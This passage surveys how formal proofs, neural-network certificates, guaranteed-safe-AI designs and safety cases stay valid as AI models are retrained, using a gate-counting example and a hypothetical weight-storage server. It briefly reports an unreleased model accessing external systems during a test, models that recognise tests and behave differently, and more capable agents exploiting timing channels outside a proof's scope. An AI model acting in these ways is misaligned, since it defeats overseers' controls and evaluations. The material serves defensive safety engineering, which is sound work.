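This works best when only the proof has to change. Suppose a programmer rewrites the gate program, and a model invents new invariants and lemmas for it. Nobody has to read them if `never_overfull`, the definitions it uses and its assumptions stay the same, because the checker confirms that the lemmas lead to the theorem. A contract can protect only the theorem and definitions, which makes it less restrictive than the contracts in CAPRI.

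The text that people have to review is also short compared with the proof. The simplest abstract specification of seL4 is about 3,000 lines, compared with more than 100,000 lines of proof, according to He and colleagues. Wang notes that theorem statements and the definitions behind them are much shorter than proof scripts. But short text can take a long time to review. The stale condition in CertiGC was easy to miss because it was in the specification of the C code, not in the main theorem.

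The workload grows quickly when models write specifications too. Suppose a release changes 100 specifications and a model writes all the new versions. If 44% are faulty, as in the SWE-PROOF audit, reviewers have 44 to find. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study in which language models reviewing specifications missed a quarter of the faulty ones. At that rate, 11 would reach customers, each with a valid proof. This is only an illustration, because the two rates come from different kinds of program. But it suggests that a second model cannot yet replace human review.

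As with SMT solvers, a failed proof attempt may mean that the code is wrong or that the search missed a proof. The search missed a proof in the historical failure on which every method in CAPRI failed. An old proof helps to distinguish the two cases because its failure shows what the change affected, as some Dafny users found. A team that regenerates every proof loses this information unless it runs the old proofs first.

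The old proof is also worth keeping because a team cannot count on a model to produce the same proof again next year, or any proof at all. Woodcock and colleagues point out that a hosted model can give different answers to the same request, and that its provider may replace it under the same name. A team can still run a stored proof through a current checker, although very large proofs strain the available tools. The Lean kernel bugs are a reason to use more than one checker.

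It seems sensible to try the old proof first, let a model repair it within a contract if it fails, and regenerate it only if the repair fails. In each case, people would review any change to the theorem, its definitions or its assumptions. How much work remains for them depends mainly on why the software changes. The no-crash specification for a library can stay almost the same through years of releases, so models could do nearly all the work of keeping its proof current. Each task in SWE-PROOF, by contrast, begins with a user who wants the program to behave differently, and somebody has to decide exactly what that user should get.

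## Formal guarantees proposed for AI systems, and what a new model version does to them

The proofs that language models have written are mostly about mathematics and ordinary software. Several research groups also want formal guarantees about AI systems, whose developers may replace the model every few months. How much of a guarantee still holds after a replacement depends on what the guarantee is about.

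Suppose the owner of the room adds a camera to stop two people from going through the gate together. A *neural network*, a program whose behaviour depends on numbers called *weights* that are set by training, classifies each picture as showing one person or two. If it outputs "two", the gate stays shut. We could try to prove a guarantee about the ordinary software around the network, such as that the gate program never lets its count exceed 50, whatever the network outputs. A guarantee about the network itself might be that it outputs "two" for every picture similar enough to a given one. The owner, however, wants a guarantee about the world, namely that the room never holds more than 50 people.

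If the supplier then sends a retrained network, the proof about the count still holds, but the proof about the network concerns weights that are no longer in use. Whether the room can overfill depends on how the new network performs with real visitors.

### The software around the model

The research agenda *AI Security Priorities* (2026) lists properties that formal verification could guarantee around AI systems. For example, verification could show that an agent works only within approved systems, that access controls decide what a process may read or write, and that limits on sending data out of the system hold. The agenda says verification cannot remove every risk, but argues that securing even some components leaves an agent fewer weaknesses to exploit.

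*From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* describes one such project, Keystone. Its researchers, at Imperial College London and EPFL in Switzerland, want to build verified *inference serving* software, which receives users' queries and runs a language model on them. Queries from different customers may share one graphics processor, so a fault in the isolation between them could be very serious.

A proof that covers every possible output of the model doesn't depend on the weights, so new weights cannot break it. But a release often brings other changes. Suppose a proof shows that an agent can write only to one folder, and the next version of the agent also gets an email tool, run by a separate program. As with the gate's remote control, the checker still accepts the old proof, but the agent can now send data anywhere. A more capable model may also find routes outside the proof's scope, such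 as the timing channels that seL4's confidentiality theorem does not cover. Operators who accepted that gap because the old model could not exploit it are then relying on an outdated assumption.

Much of AI safety also falls outside these guarantees, since a perfectly isolated model can still give its authorised user harmful advice. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, welcomes verified software but says it is no substitute for working on AI safety.

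### What a certificate for a neural network states

*Position*, a paper that calls formal methods the principled foundation of safe AI, proposes proving safety properties of trained models themselves. A certificate of this kind usually has the form

for every input *x* in *X*, the output *f*(*x*) is in *Y*

where *f* is the network with one particular set of weights, *X* is a set of inputs and *Y* is the set of acceptable outputs.

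For the gate, suppose that other software has reduced each picture to two numbers between 0 and 1, the width *x*₁ and the height *x*₂ of the figure at the gate. The network then computes

*h*₁ = max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂)

*h*₂ = max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1)

*y* = *h*₁ − 0.5*h*₂

and answers "two people" if *y* is positive. A wide, low figure suggests two people, while one that is both wide and tall may be a single person close to the camera.

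One picture of two people has *x*₁ = 0.8 and *x*₂ = 0.3, which gives *y* = 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.45. We want to certify that the answer stays "two" if either number changes by up to 0.1. There are infinitely many such inputs, so we can't test them all. *Interval bounds* instead work out the lowest and highest value that each quantity could have:

- *h*₁ is at least 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3.
- *h*₂ is at most 0.9 + 0.4 − 1 = 0.3.
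- *y* is therefore at least 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15.

The lower bound is positive, so the certificate holds.

Suppose retraining changes only one weight, from 0.5 to 1.2. The lower bound becomes 0.3 − 0.36 = −0.06, so the certificate fails, even though the network still answers correctly for every input in the set. The bound is too pessimistic because it combines the lowest *h*₁, which occurs only when *x*₁ = 0.7, with the highest *h*₂, which occurs only when *x*₁ = 0.9. If we split the range of *x*₁ at 0.8 and bound each half separately, we get 0.06 and 0.04. Both are positive, so we have a certificate again.

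| Weight on *h*₂ | Bound for the whole range | Lower of the two bounds after splitting | True minimum of *y* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 1.2 | −0.06 | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| 1.3 | −0.09 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 2.0 | −0.30 | −0.20 | −0.10 |

With a weight of 2, the network really is wrong for some inputs. At *x*₁ = 0.9 and *x*₂ = 0.4, *y* is 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, and the gate opens for two people. The original picture still gives 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, so testing only that picture would not reveal the fault. A failed certificate is therefore as ambiguous as a failed SMT query.

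A certificate can allow for some retraining in advance. The bound for the whole range stays positive as long as this one weight is below 1, so we could certify all those values at once, much as the gate's designer could prove the theorem for every limit up to 255. But retraining normally changes all the weights. If the small network's nine weights and added constants may all change at once, interval bounds guarantee the right answer only for changes of up to about 0.03 each.

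An assumption behind the certificate can also stop being true while the weights stay the same. If the owner moves the camera, or visitors wear thick coats in winter, real pictures may fall outside *X*.

### How much of the proof survives retraining

The table also shows that a verifier can reuse an earlier split. When the weight changes from 1.2 to 1.3, a verifier that starts afresh tries the whole range, fails, and then tries the two halves. One that reuses the split starts with the halves, so it calculates two bounds instead of three.

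*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea in a tool called IVAN. The tool records the splits from the original proof, removes those that helped little, and starts from the rest when it checks an updated network, such as one compressed by storing its weights less precisely. On average, this made verification 2.4 times as fast for image classifiers and 3.8 times as fast for ACAS Xu, a set of networks for avoiding aircraft collisions. Reusing the splits shortens the search for a proof, but IVAN must still calculate new bounds for every part.

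These networks are tiny by current standards. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons in its hidden layers and about 13,000 weights. Kimi K2, an open-weight language model that Moonshot released in 2025, has about a trillion weights, some 75 million times as many. Verification competitions have included an image classifier with about 138 million weights, so 13,000 is far from the limit, but a speed-up of two to four times does little to close the gap with Kimi K2.

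Besides the problem of size, there is the problem of defining *Y*. It is the positive numbers for the camera, but for a chatbot someone would have to define in logic which answers are acceptable. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies published between 2022 and 2026, found that automatic translations from ordinary language into formal specifications usually have correct syntax but often the wrong meaning.

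*Provably Safe AI*, another FAR.AI talk, proposes extracting a program from a trained network and verifying the program instead of the network. In what the speaker calls a toy example, an automated method studied a network that had learned to add numbers and produced a Python program for the same task. The researchers then translated the program into Dafny and proved that it adds any numbers correctly, not only those in the training data. If a team runs the extracted program instead of the network, the proof ages like any other Dafny proof. If the team keeps the network, it must also show that the network matches the program, and it has to repeat the extraction after retraining because the new network may have learned a different algorithm.

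Some certificates are less sensitive to the exact weights. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the plan for a British research programme, gives the example of Lyapunov functions, which engineers use to show that a system settles down. Let *x* be the difference between a room's temperature and its target, and suppose a controller halves *x* every minute. The function *V*(*x*) = *x*² then falls to a quarter of its value each minute, which proves that the temperature approaches the target. If a retrained controller multiplies *x* by 0.8 instead, *V* still falls, to 0.64 of its value, so the same certificate works. If the new controller overshoots and multiplies *x* by −1.1, *V* grows by 21% a minute and the check fails.

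People cannot find such a function by hand for complicated systems. Ammann's programme would therefore train a second neural network to serve as *V* and have a small, trusted program check it, which takes much less computation than searching for it. When a certificate fails, the system would store the counterexample and use it in the next search.

### World model, specification and verifier

The most ambitious proposal covers the effects of AI systems on the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, describes a family of approaches with three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a checkable certificate that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. This resembles Jackson's relation between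 requirements, specifications and the environment, but the guarantee can be a limit on a probability.

For the gate, the specification might be that the chance of anyone entering uncounted is at most 1% per evening. Suppose the world model allows for up to 400 openings an evening and, at each one, a chance of at most 1 in 100,000 that a second person slips past the camera. The verifier only has to multiply:

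400 × 1/100,000 = 0.004

or 0.4%, so the gate meets the specification.

Each component ages differently. The specification changes when people's views change, for instance if the fire authority decides that 1% is too high. The verifier should age the least, although Lean's kernel bugs show that even a proof checker needs updates. The world model is the most fragile. If a retrained network misses a second person ten times as often, the true limit rises to 4%, although the old calculation is still correct for the old miss rate. Visitors can cause the same increase by learning to walk close together.

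Replacing the number in the world model also takes a long time. We would need about 300,000 openings without a miss to conclude with 95% confidence that the chance of a miss is below 1 in 100,000. At 400 openings an evening, that would take 750 evenings, or more than two years, and the supplier will probably have replaced the network again by then. The owner could save time by running the new network on old recordings, provided that visitors still behave as they did in those recordings.

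A developer can also require a certificate for each decision instead of one for the model. In a *gatekeeper* arrangement, an action proposed by an AI system goes ahead only if it comes with a valid proof that it is acceptable. A new model version needs no certificate of its own, because the gatekeeper checks every action it proposes. The guarantee still depends on the world model, and a more capable system may propose actions whose consequences the world model describes badly.

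### Objections to guarantees about the physical world

Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that nobody will obtain strong guarantees about how AI systems behave in the physical world. At best, people may get guarantees about rough approximations over short periods. Dickson wrote that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules, and that even with one, accurate enough data about the starting conditions would be very hard to collect. Dickson found it puzzling that leading advocates had mostly dismissed limits that engineers had understood for decades. *Formal Verification is Overrated* similarly argues that some proposals would need the equivalent of a thousand years of progress in biology.

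Steve Omohundro, an advocate of provably safe AI, replied that he agreed with most of Dickson's specific comments but drew different conclusions. He expected that within a decade adversaries would be much more powerful and AI systems much better at mathematics. The second expectation has come true, as the machine-written proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem and of 123 software libraries show. But that progress mainly helps the verifier. Even if a model can prove almost anything about the gate's world model, its proofs don't establish how often visitors walk close together.

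The framework offers a partial answer to Dickson, since a certificate is relative to a world model, which can allow for ignorance. Ammann wants the modelling language to cover both ordinary probabilities and cases where nobody can assign a probability. The gate's specification holds for any chance of a miss up to 1 in 40,000, so the owner's estimate could be two and a half times too low without breaking the guarantee. This makes the certificate more durable, but somebody still has to judge whether the margin is wide enough.

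The evidence on AI agents so far fits Dickson's remark about short periods. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* identifies runtime monitoring, which checks an agent's actions as they happen, as the most mature approach and the only one with demonstrated use in production. The guarantees from monitoring cover only one step or a few. In one study of agents that carry out customer transactions, blocking most individually unsafe actions did not reliably lead the agents to complete the whole task safely.

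The US standards institute NIST (2026) also argued against relying on fixed safeguards. It presented a proof that extends Kurt Gödel's reasoning about the limits of formal systems to AI, and concluded that the proof supports continuously monitoring and updating AI systems. Results like Gödel's generally show that no single method can settle every case, but they don't rule out proofs of particular properties, such as the small certificate for the camera.

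### How ARIA's programme changed course

The largest test of Dalrymple's ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple was the programme's first director. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that AI could work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would help build consensus that powerful AI should operate only through gatekeepers.

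In November 2025, ARIA stopped selecting a team to develop specialised AI for the programme. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected, so general models would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for the team into tools for modelling and verification.

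ARIA later cancelled the second phase of its projects on systems that control physical processes, but let the first-phase projects finish. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, AI's rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available, which weakened the case for demonstrating a safer way to deploy it. Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, adds that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now focuses on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

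In a 2026 funding call, ARIA sought teams to build and verify security-critical components, and others to attack them. It then chose eight projects, worth £22 million in total. Their aims include containing AI agents and protecting code on millions of Android devices. Keystone received its funding through the same call.

ARIA has therefore moved funding towards guarantees about ordinary software, which also hold up best when a new model version arrives. Its stated reasons were urgency and the chance of faster results, not durability. It hasn't abandoned physical systems. Ammann describes a possible design with a main controller, a monitor that watches it and a backup controller that takes over when necessary, all certified together. If the proof allows for any behaviour by the main controller, developers can retrain that controller without redoing the proof, as long as the monitor, the backup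 and the physical equipment stay the same.

Ammann's plan counts success partly by whether verified systems survive "real-world change". It proposes a database that stores programs, specifications and proofs with their history, and can reject changes that lack a valid proof. A separate monitor would compare new observations with the world model and warn people when the two no longer match. For the gate, those observations could be occasional head counts in the room.

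Anyone who receives a certificate from another organisation also needs a reason to believe that it applies to the version in use. A fingerprint of the weights could provide this for a neural network, much as ProofPatch fingerprints Lean definitions. It would reveal that the supplier had replaced the camera's network, but not that the visitors had changed their habits. The programme ends in late 2027, and Ammann lists the maintenance of its open-source tools after that as an open question.

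## Keeping an AI safety case valid as the system changes

A fingerprint of the weights can show that a supplier has replaced a network, but it can't show which safety claims depended on the old one. Engineers in older industries record these dependencies in the safety case itself, so they can work out what a change affects.

### Tracing a change through the argument

Kelly and McDermid, in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, divide a safety case into four elements: requirements, evidence, the argument that connects them, and context, which includes assumptions. They draw the argument as a tree, with the main claim at the top, supporting claims below it, and the evidence at the bottom. Each assumption appears beside the claim that relies on it.

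In their example of a computer control system, a formal proof is one piece of evidence at the bottom of the tree, supporting the claim that one hazard cannot occur. Two other hazards must stay below a set probability, such as one in a million per year, and the evidence for this is a calculation of how component failures could combine. A separate branch supports the claim that the developers took enough care with the software. So even a perfect proof would support only part of the main claim.

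When something changes, the engineers mark the evidence or assumptions that the change calls into question, then follow the links upwards to every claim that depends on them. Doubt about an assumption spreads further than doubt about evidence, because it also affects the claims below the one the assumption is attached to. To repair the argument, the engineers can gather new evidence, restrict how people may use the system, or weaken the claim. They then have to check whether the repair has undermined anything else.

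Kelly and McDermid apply this to a nuclear reactor's shutdown system, which must respond within 5 seconds. Analysis of the program gave a worst case of 2.7 seconds, and the slowest test took 2.4. If someone later finds a fault in the analysis tool, the 2.7-second figure no longer counts, but the tests still support the claim, with 2.6 seconds to spare. The argument is weaker, but it can stand while the engineers rerun the analysis with a corrected tool. If the new result is 2.9 seconds, they only have to change the figure in the analysis branch of the argument. They must also preserve the assumption that the timings for individual processor instructions are right. Arm stopped publishing such timings for its newer chips.

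The case stays valid because it has a safety margin and two independent kinds of evidence. Kelly and McDermid recommend both for arguments that must withstand change. They also suggest recording why a change did not affect a claim, so that others can check the decision later.

Their method finds everything a change might affect, and engineers then have to rule out the false alarms. *Safety Case Maintenance*, a literature review, concludes that existing methods generally flag more than a change affects. It also reports that companies still do this work by hand, which is expensive and leads to errors. Engineers also can't trace a change that nobody has noticed. Kelly and McDermid mention a warning buzzer in British trains. If it sounds too often, drivers may learn to cancel it without thinking, and the assumption that they respond to warnings would then be false.

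### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after fuel leaked onto a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. A safety case drawn up in 2004–05 had declared the aircraft safe. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry that reported in 2009, later summarised its lessons for the nuclear industry in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017). He wrote that the manufacturer had prepared the safety case without involving the people who operated the aircraft, and that very few of them knew the case existed. He also wrote that the case left 40% of the risks without a proper solution, including the one that destroyed the aircraft.

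Haddon-Cave found that safety cases for old military aircraft generally described them "as designed" and ignored deterioration and maintenance problems. The Nimrods dated from the 1960s, and the air force had repeatedly postponed their retirement. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* reports that after a serious incident on another Nimrod in November 2004, nobody considered what it meant for the fleet or its safety case. *The Nimrod Review*, the inquiry's report, also describes how trying to cut costs by 20% in five years distracted the defence logistics organisation from safety.

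Ageing explains only part of the failure. The dangerous layout of fuel and hot pipes had existed for decades, so a careful first version of the case should have identified it. But people can easily make the same "as designed" mistake with a verified system, since its proof applies only to a model of the system.

Haddon-Cave recommended shorter "risk cases" that operators and maintainers would play a major part in writing and keeping up to date. Nuclear operators in Britain already have to review and reassess their safety cases periodically under site licences enforced by ONR, the nuclear regulator.

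### What AI developers have adopted

Safety cases became a prominent idea in 2024 for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. That year, *Safety cases for frontier AI*, by Buhl and colleagues, urged governments to encourage companies to produce and share safety cases. Later in 2024, *Dynamic Safety Cases for Frontier AI*, by Cârlan and colleagues, proposed using software to help keep the cases current. Developers would attach measurable indicators to the claims, and a reading outside the expected range would prompt them to revise the argument.

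The UK AI Security Institute also took up the subject in 2024, and its researchers have drafted sample arguments. One relies on a model being unable to carry out dangerous cyberattacks, so developers would have to test that ability again in each stronger model. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise this work for focusing on the decision to release a model. In older industries, they write, a safety case covers a system from the start of development until it goes out of service. Aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions throughout their development, and not crashing in tests is only part of the evidence.

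In 2026, OpenAI began to require something similar during training. That August, it paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) after an unreleased model had accessed external systems during a cybersecurity test, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Six weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any such frontier run continues. The company treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability adds complexity that makes aviation's standard of rigour hard to reach.

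*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes how OpenAI wants to review its safety cases. A member of another team writes a dissenting report that looks for weaknesses, and the training team has to answer it. Any senior reviewer can veto the training run. If someone discovers a problem that may invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, the company must immediately start its plan to pause all affected runs.

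In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described different safeguards for three stages. During research, the company keeps models in isolated environments. When staff start using a model, the company tests whether it behaves as intended and monitors it closely. After public release, the safeguards must also prevent large-scale misuse. A safety argument written for one stage would therefore need revising before the model moves to the next. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI reviews its broader governance framework at least every 12 months, and that updates are due if a model's capabilities change materially or new integrations raise the risk.

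### Five changes in one year

Consider an imaginary AI company that keeps its model weights on one storage server. Other programs run on the same machine, including AI agents that help to maintain it. The server has a verified kernel similar to seL4, and the company claims that no unauthorised process can read the stored weights. The claim rests on four premises:

- P1: a sound proof checker accepts the proof that the kernel in use keeps data confidential.
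- P2: the processor and other hardware behave as the proof's model predicts.
- P3: only the program that loads the weights has permission to read them, and it does not pass them on.
- P4: no other process can work out the weights by measuring how long operations take.

The table shows the safety case over a year. The costs are illustrative, based on the examples described earlier, mainly seL4, and a real project's costs could easily fall outside these ranges.

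| Change | Premise affected | Would an automatic check notice? | What people must redo | Illustrative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February: new processor | P2, perhaps P1 | the proof checker would not; a comparison with a hardware list would | confirm that the proof covers it, adapt the proof, repeat hardware tests | days to weeks; possibly years for a new architecture |
| April: proof assistant upgrade | P1 | yes, if someone reruns the proof | repair proof scripts | 2 weeks to 5 months for one person |
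| June: new kernel feature | P1 | yes, if the checked configuration includes it | extend the specification and proof, review the new specification | 0.25 to 24 person-months |
| September: new model version | P3 and P4 | only a change in permissions | review programs with access, repeat attack tests | no kernel proof work; up to several weeks of review |
| November: newly recognised timing leak | P4 | no | assess the leak, isolate the server, perhaps prove a new property | 1.8 to 41 person-months |

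The lower figure for the processor is Klein's estimate for adapting the seL4 proof to another board with a supported architecture. If the company moved to a new architecture, it could be without a confidentiality proof for years, as seL4 was on 64-bit Arm.

The estimate for the prover upgrade comes from the Isabelle archive, which had one error per 1,072 to 2,092 lines when its maintainers moved it to the next Isabelle release. At that rate, a million-line proof would have about 480 to 930 errors. If each repair takes between ten minutes and an hour, which is only a guess, repairing them all would take 80 to 930 hours. The company can safely postpone this work, because the old version still accepts the proof. It becomes urgent only if someone finds a soundness bug in the old version.

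In June, the amount of work depends mainly on how many invariants the feature affects. The lower figure comes from seL4's batching call and the upper one from its interrupts, page tables and address spaces. The upper figure dates from before seL4 had a confidentiality proof, so repairing that proof would take extra work. The claim remains valid in the meantime if the company keeps the old kernel on the server. But if a programmer enables the feature through a build option that the proof does not cover, the checker still accepts the proof, even though it applies to a different configuration.

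The new model version comes with a program that scans the weights for signs of tampering, so it needs permission to read them. The kernel proof still holds, but P3 as written is now false. Someone has to review the scanner and then reword the premise. The maintenance agents also use the new model, which may be better at finding attacks outside the proof's scope. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) stresses that the safety of an AI system depends on how its filters, monitoring, identity checks and other processes interact, so reviewing the scanner alone would not be enough. There is no record of how much work a review like this takes. As a rough comparison, SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Delays the Training of Its Latest AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports a delay of at least six weeks to make sure the model meets safety standards, but that work presumably covers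 much more than access to weights.

In November, researchers publish an attack that lets one process learn another's data from small differences in timing. As with Spectre, nothing on the server has changed. Suppose the attack reveals 1,000 bits per second. A model with a trillion weights of one byte each has 8 × 10¹² bits, so copying it would take

8 × 10¹² / 1,000 = 8 × 10⁹ seconds

or about 250 years. That seems a comfortable margin. But if the weights are encrypted and a process can obtain the encrypted file, it needs only the key. A typical key has 256 bits, which the attack would reveal in about a quarter of a second.

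The quickest response is to move all other programs to another machine. In Kelly and McDermid's terms, this restricts the context so that the claim is true again. A lasting solution may need proof work. The table's range for that work runs from the effort of closing the leak in seL4's scheduler to the effort of seL4's entire first confidentiality proof. Even the upper figure may be too low, since proofs about timing channels are still at the research stage.

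Assuming no new architecture and excluding September's review, the year's proof work totals about 3 to 71 person-months. The kernel feature and the timing leak account for about 90% of the upper figure. Language models have probably reduced the effort of writing proofs since most of these figures were recorded, but they would not have helped in February or November unless someone had asked whether P2 and P4 were still true.

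### What the case should record

An automatic comparison could have caught the new processor if the safety case named the old one. The case should therefore list the exact versions of the kernel source, build options, compiler, processor and proof checker, in a form that a program can compare with the real server every day. The same program can compare the current permissions with the approved list, which would catch the scanner in September.

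No program can check P4 in this way, so a particular person has to be responsible for it. The entry might look like this:

```
assumption:  no other process can infer the weights from timing
evidence:    attack tests of 3 March, processor revision 2
owner:       head of hardware security
expires:     3 September, or earlier if any of these happens:
             - new processor or firmware
             - new program or model version on the server
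             - newly published timing attack
on expiry:   move all other programs off the server
```

The expiry conditions combine a date with events because either could fail alone. An attack published the day after a review would go unconsidered for months if the only condition were a date, and the owner might not recognise a listed event when it happened. *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change* (Jaradat, Graydon and Bate, 2014) notes that changes to a system's operation or environment, as well as its design, can invalidate evidence, which is why the list includes a new program on the server. The UK Military Aviation Authority's guidance, *MASSC Issue 3*, provides a checklist for describing the operating context.

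The case should also name someone to review the specification, other than the engineer who repairs the proof or the person supervising a model that repairs it. For the feature added in June, the reviewer has to decide whether the new specification still forbids everything people mean by "reading the weights". The staff who run the server should take part, because they know which programs actually use it. When the company decides in April to stay on the old proof assistant, it should record why, so that if someone later finds a soundness bug, the team can see that the decision no longer holds.

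### Should tests and monitoring carry more weight?

Tests are much easier to renew than proofs. The company could repeat its attack tests on the new processor overnight, and a monitor that watches for large transfers out of the server works with any kernel. Speed matters when models change every few months. *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (The News International, 2026) reports that David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, left OpenAI and said that its sprint from launch to launch leaves too little room for care. A team under that pressure is unlikely to wait a year for someone to restore a proof.

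Feakins and colleagues also discuss a broader objection by Greenblatt, who works on AI alignment. He thinks safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Haddon-Cave similarly complained that people writing safety cases set out to show that equipment was safe when they should have asked what might make it unsafe. Feakins and colleagues reply that a good safety case requires collecting evidence about risks throughout development.

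Tests go out of date too. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that failed in ways the company's existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI noticed the failures during limited internal use, paused access and built new evaluations before restoring it. The episode is evidence both that tests go out of date and that developers can replace them. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently. 卜 reports that OpenAI's training guidelines tell developers to watch for this. The kernel proof does not have this weakness, because it covers whatever a program tries to do through the kernel.

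Attackers also search for the rare faults that random tests tend to miss, as ShardStore's tests did. An attempt to prove confidentiality would fail on such a fault, however rare. Monitoring also adds computing overhead, which Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts at about 20% for OpenAI's new monitoring.

For the storage server, tests are therefore a poor substitute for the proof in P1, but tests and monitoring are the main evidence for the other three premises. They can also support P1 temporarily. If a security flaw forces the company to install a new kernel before its proof is ready, test results can support the claim in the meantime, as the measured response times did for the reactor. The company should then state in the safety case that the claim is weaker and set a deadline for the proof.
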